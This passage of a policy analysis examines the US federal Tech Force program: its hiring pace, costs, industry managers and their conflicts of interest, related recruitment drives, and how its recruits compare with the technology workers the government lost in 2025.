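In May, Tech Force director Kevin Hennecken was aiming for 300 to 500 people by the end of the summer. The program had reached the top of that range by mid-November, so hiring sped up greatly after a very slow start. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would meet its goal.

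The figures for interest and applications show that many people wanted the jobs, but they give little indication of how many could do them, because OPM had not yet tested the applicants. A count of hires can mislead too. In the May figures, about 19 of every 20 people hired had not started work. Dividing 500 by 6,000 would not give the applicants' success rate, because Tech Force kept recruiting after February and added a cybersecurity role in April.

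Tech Force hiring should have been fast because it uses Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual rating and ranking. OPM tests the applicants and sends agencies a shared list, and each agency then interviews, hires and pays the people it wants. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) dates the first lists, for software and data engineers, to March.

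Most of the delays came after that. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies' personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and were not used to hiring from a central list. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding. Eric Sidle, who holds the same post at Housing and Urban Development, said personnel offices had other priorities to balance. The cuts may have made this worse, because administrative jobs were among the hardest hit at the science agencies.

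Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His employer, GSA, then temporarily put him on leave. Officials may now be less willing to describe other hiring obstacles in public.

The older Presidential Management Fellows program had a similar weakness. OPM chose the finalists, but agencies decided whether to hire them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job in the ten years before the program ended in 2025. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably discouraged some agencies from hiring them.

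Tech Force fellows cost agencies far more than that in salary. They earn between $150,000 and $200,000, so 1,000 of them would cost $150 million to $200 million a year before benefits, which agencies have to pay from their existing budgets. The fellows enter at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the main federal pay scale, and the first to start at OPM had graduated from college the year before. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills typical of that grade, and that it was unclear how their pay would affect morale on the teams they joined.

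Higher pay directly addresses an obstacle that both Biden's task force and the America First Policy Institute had identified. The US Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000.

### Companies and their managers

About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, have agreed to support Tech Force. They offer training and promise to consider fellows for jobs afterward. They also lend experienced managers, who take leave to run teams of younger engineers. Only three or four of these managers were joining in May 2026.

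The managers could make up for some of the fellows' inexperience, but many of them are due shares or options that they will receive only after several more years. Federal conflict of interest rules bar employees from taking official actions that could unduly benefit them financially. In March the Justice Department approved OPM's plan to let managers keep these pay packages while they work for the government, which worried ethics experts. A manager who is due Nvidia shares, for example, has a financial stake in whether an agency buys more Nvidia chips. The agency could exclude that manager from the decision, but it might then lose the advice of the person who knows most about chips.

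### Other recruitment drives

USDS, which had about 90 staff by April 2026, could recruit without following most of these rules. The National Design Studio, which Trump created by executive order in August 2025 to improve government websites, has the same freedom. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads it. Several of its staff came from DOGE, so part of its growth came from moving technologists within the government rather than adding new ones.

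OPM widened its recruitment in the spring of 2026. Its *News Releases* page lists a drive for early-career staff on March 30 and another for project managers on April 1. When OPM set a target for early-career hires in August, it also told agencies to put technology at the center of their recruiting.

Tech Force has also added tracks for single agencies. NASA Force began in March and the Pentagon's War Force in June (Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). War Force is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, automation and data systems (Jamison (2026), in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Kupor plans more such tracks (Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). Officials have announced what they want, but agencies may not have the money for the jobs, and suitable people may not take them.

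A vacancy is somewhat better evidence, because an agency normally needs approval to post one. In February 2026, the six agencies that had lost the most IT management staff were all advertising IT jobs, so they evidently had not meant to do without all of those employees. But a vacancy adds no capacity until someone starts work, and an agency can advertise a job for months, cancel it or fill it with someone from another agency.

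The Pentagon received more than 15,000 applications for its cyber apprenticeships and closed the process early (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Interest may be weaker elsewhere. In November, after Kupor and the transportation secretary visited a Texas university to recruit students, Government Executive reported that young workers were losing interest in federal jobs.

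### The Digital Corps class of 2024

Nextgov/FCW reported in May 2026 that the Digital Corps had brought in no new fellows since Trump returned to office. In July, the Corps still graduated its largest class so far (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so these fellows joined in 2024, during the AI talent surge.

In February 2025, a source said that 55 of the program's 70 employees were about to lose their jobs. The remaining 15 would hardly have made up a record class, so many of the 55 must have kept their jobs or got them back, probably through the court orders that reinstated probationary staff. This also makes it less likely that 90 percent of the surge's recruits had gone for good by April 2025.

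The graduating class shows what early-career staff can do if they stay. U.S. Digital Corps' *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* describes fellows who built a public dashboard on organ transplants, and credits the dashboard with reducing the number of organs that went to patients out of turn. They also moved patient safety data from contractors' systems to the government's own. Kupor said at the graduation that the government had "starved for talent".

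### The recruits and the people who left

About 500 Tech Force recruits would replace about 3 percent of the government's net loss of 17,228 technology workers in 2025, and a full class of 1,000 would replace about 6 percent. Even if Tech Force hired 1,000 people every year, it would never have more than about 2,000 at work, because each class leaves after two years. Agencies also hire technologists through their regular hiring process, but in 2025 they hired only about 12 for every 100 who left.

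Tech Force compares more favorably with the AI talent surge, which brought in about 250 people in its first year. Tech Force had twice as many at work after 11 months. The comparison is rough because the surge's total also included lawyers and recruiters, and many Tech Force fellows do not specialize in AI.

The fellows are also much less experienced than many of the people who left. A recent graduate may know the newest AI tools better than a department's former security chief did, and could be more productive on a new application. But the graduate does not know the agency, and neither do the managers from industry, though they can teach good engineering practice.

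Tech Force's work overlaps only partly with AI oversight. Its listed projects include deploying AI, building applications and updating data systems. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the list does not include testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, though it thinks such work would fit the program and attract strong applicants. An engineer who installs a chatbot at an agency can learn a lot about how it fails, but testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon takes different skills.

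Nextgov/FCW asked Kupor whether the layoffs and turmoil of 2025 had made it harder to recruit. "The answer is unequivocally no," he said. The number of applicants supports his claim for junior jobs. It is much weaker evidence about experienced specialists, whom Tech Force mostly does not try to hire, except as managers on leave. It also does not show how many people would have applied without the cuts.

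Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service worried that the administration was rebuilding teams it had just closed and would fill them with loyalists. He has a point about duplication. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) compares Tech Force with USDS, 18F and the Digital Corps. Kupor answered that agencies employ Tech Force fellows directly, while GSA employed the staff of 18F and the Digital Corps. Despite that real difference, the programs recruit similar people for similar work. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for new federal jobs, but not for Tech Force, so former 18F staff have no advantage if they apply.

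Stier's fear about loyalty is harder to assess, though there seems to be no public evidence that Tech Force chose anyone for their politics. The essay question and the committees led by political appointees gave him reason to worry, and Tech Force teams report directly to agency heads or people those heads choose. But OPM screens Tech Force applicants with a technical test, and its guidance on the essays covers ordinary competitive jobs, so the essay question may never have applied to them.

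The fellows have little protection if their work displeases someone. As Schedule A employees, most will spend their whole term without full protection against dismissal, much like the AI specialists who joined in 2024.

The first fellows started in May 2026, so they will begin to leave in the spring of 2028. In November Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, proposed giving technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The White House could do something similar on its own by letting fellows who finish their term apply for permanent posts without competing against the public. Without either change, fellows who want to stay after learning how their agencies work will have to go through the ordinary hiring process.
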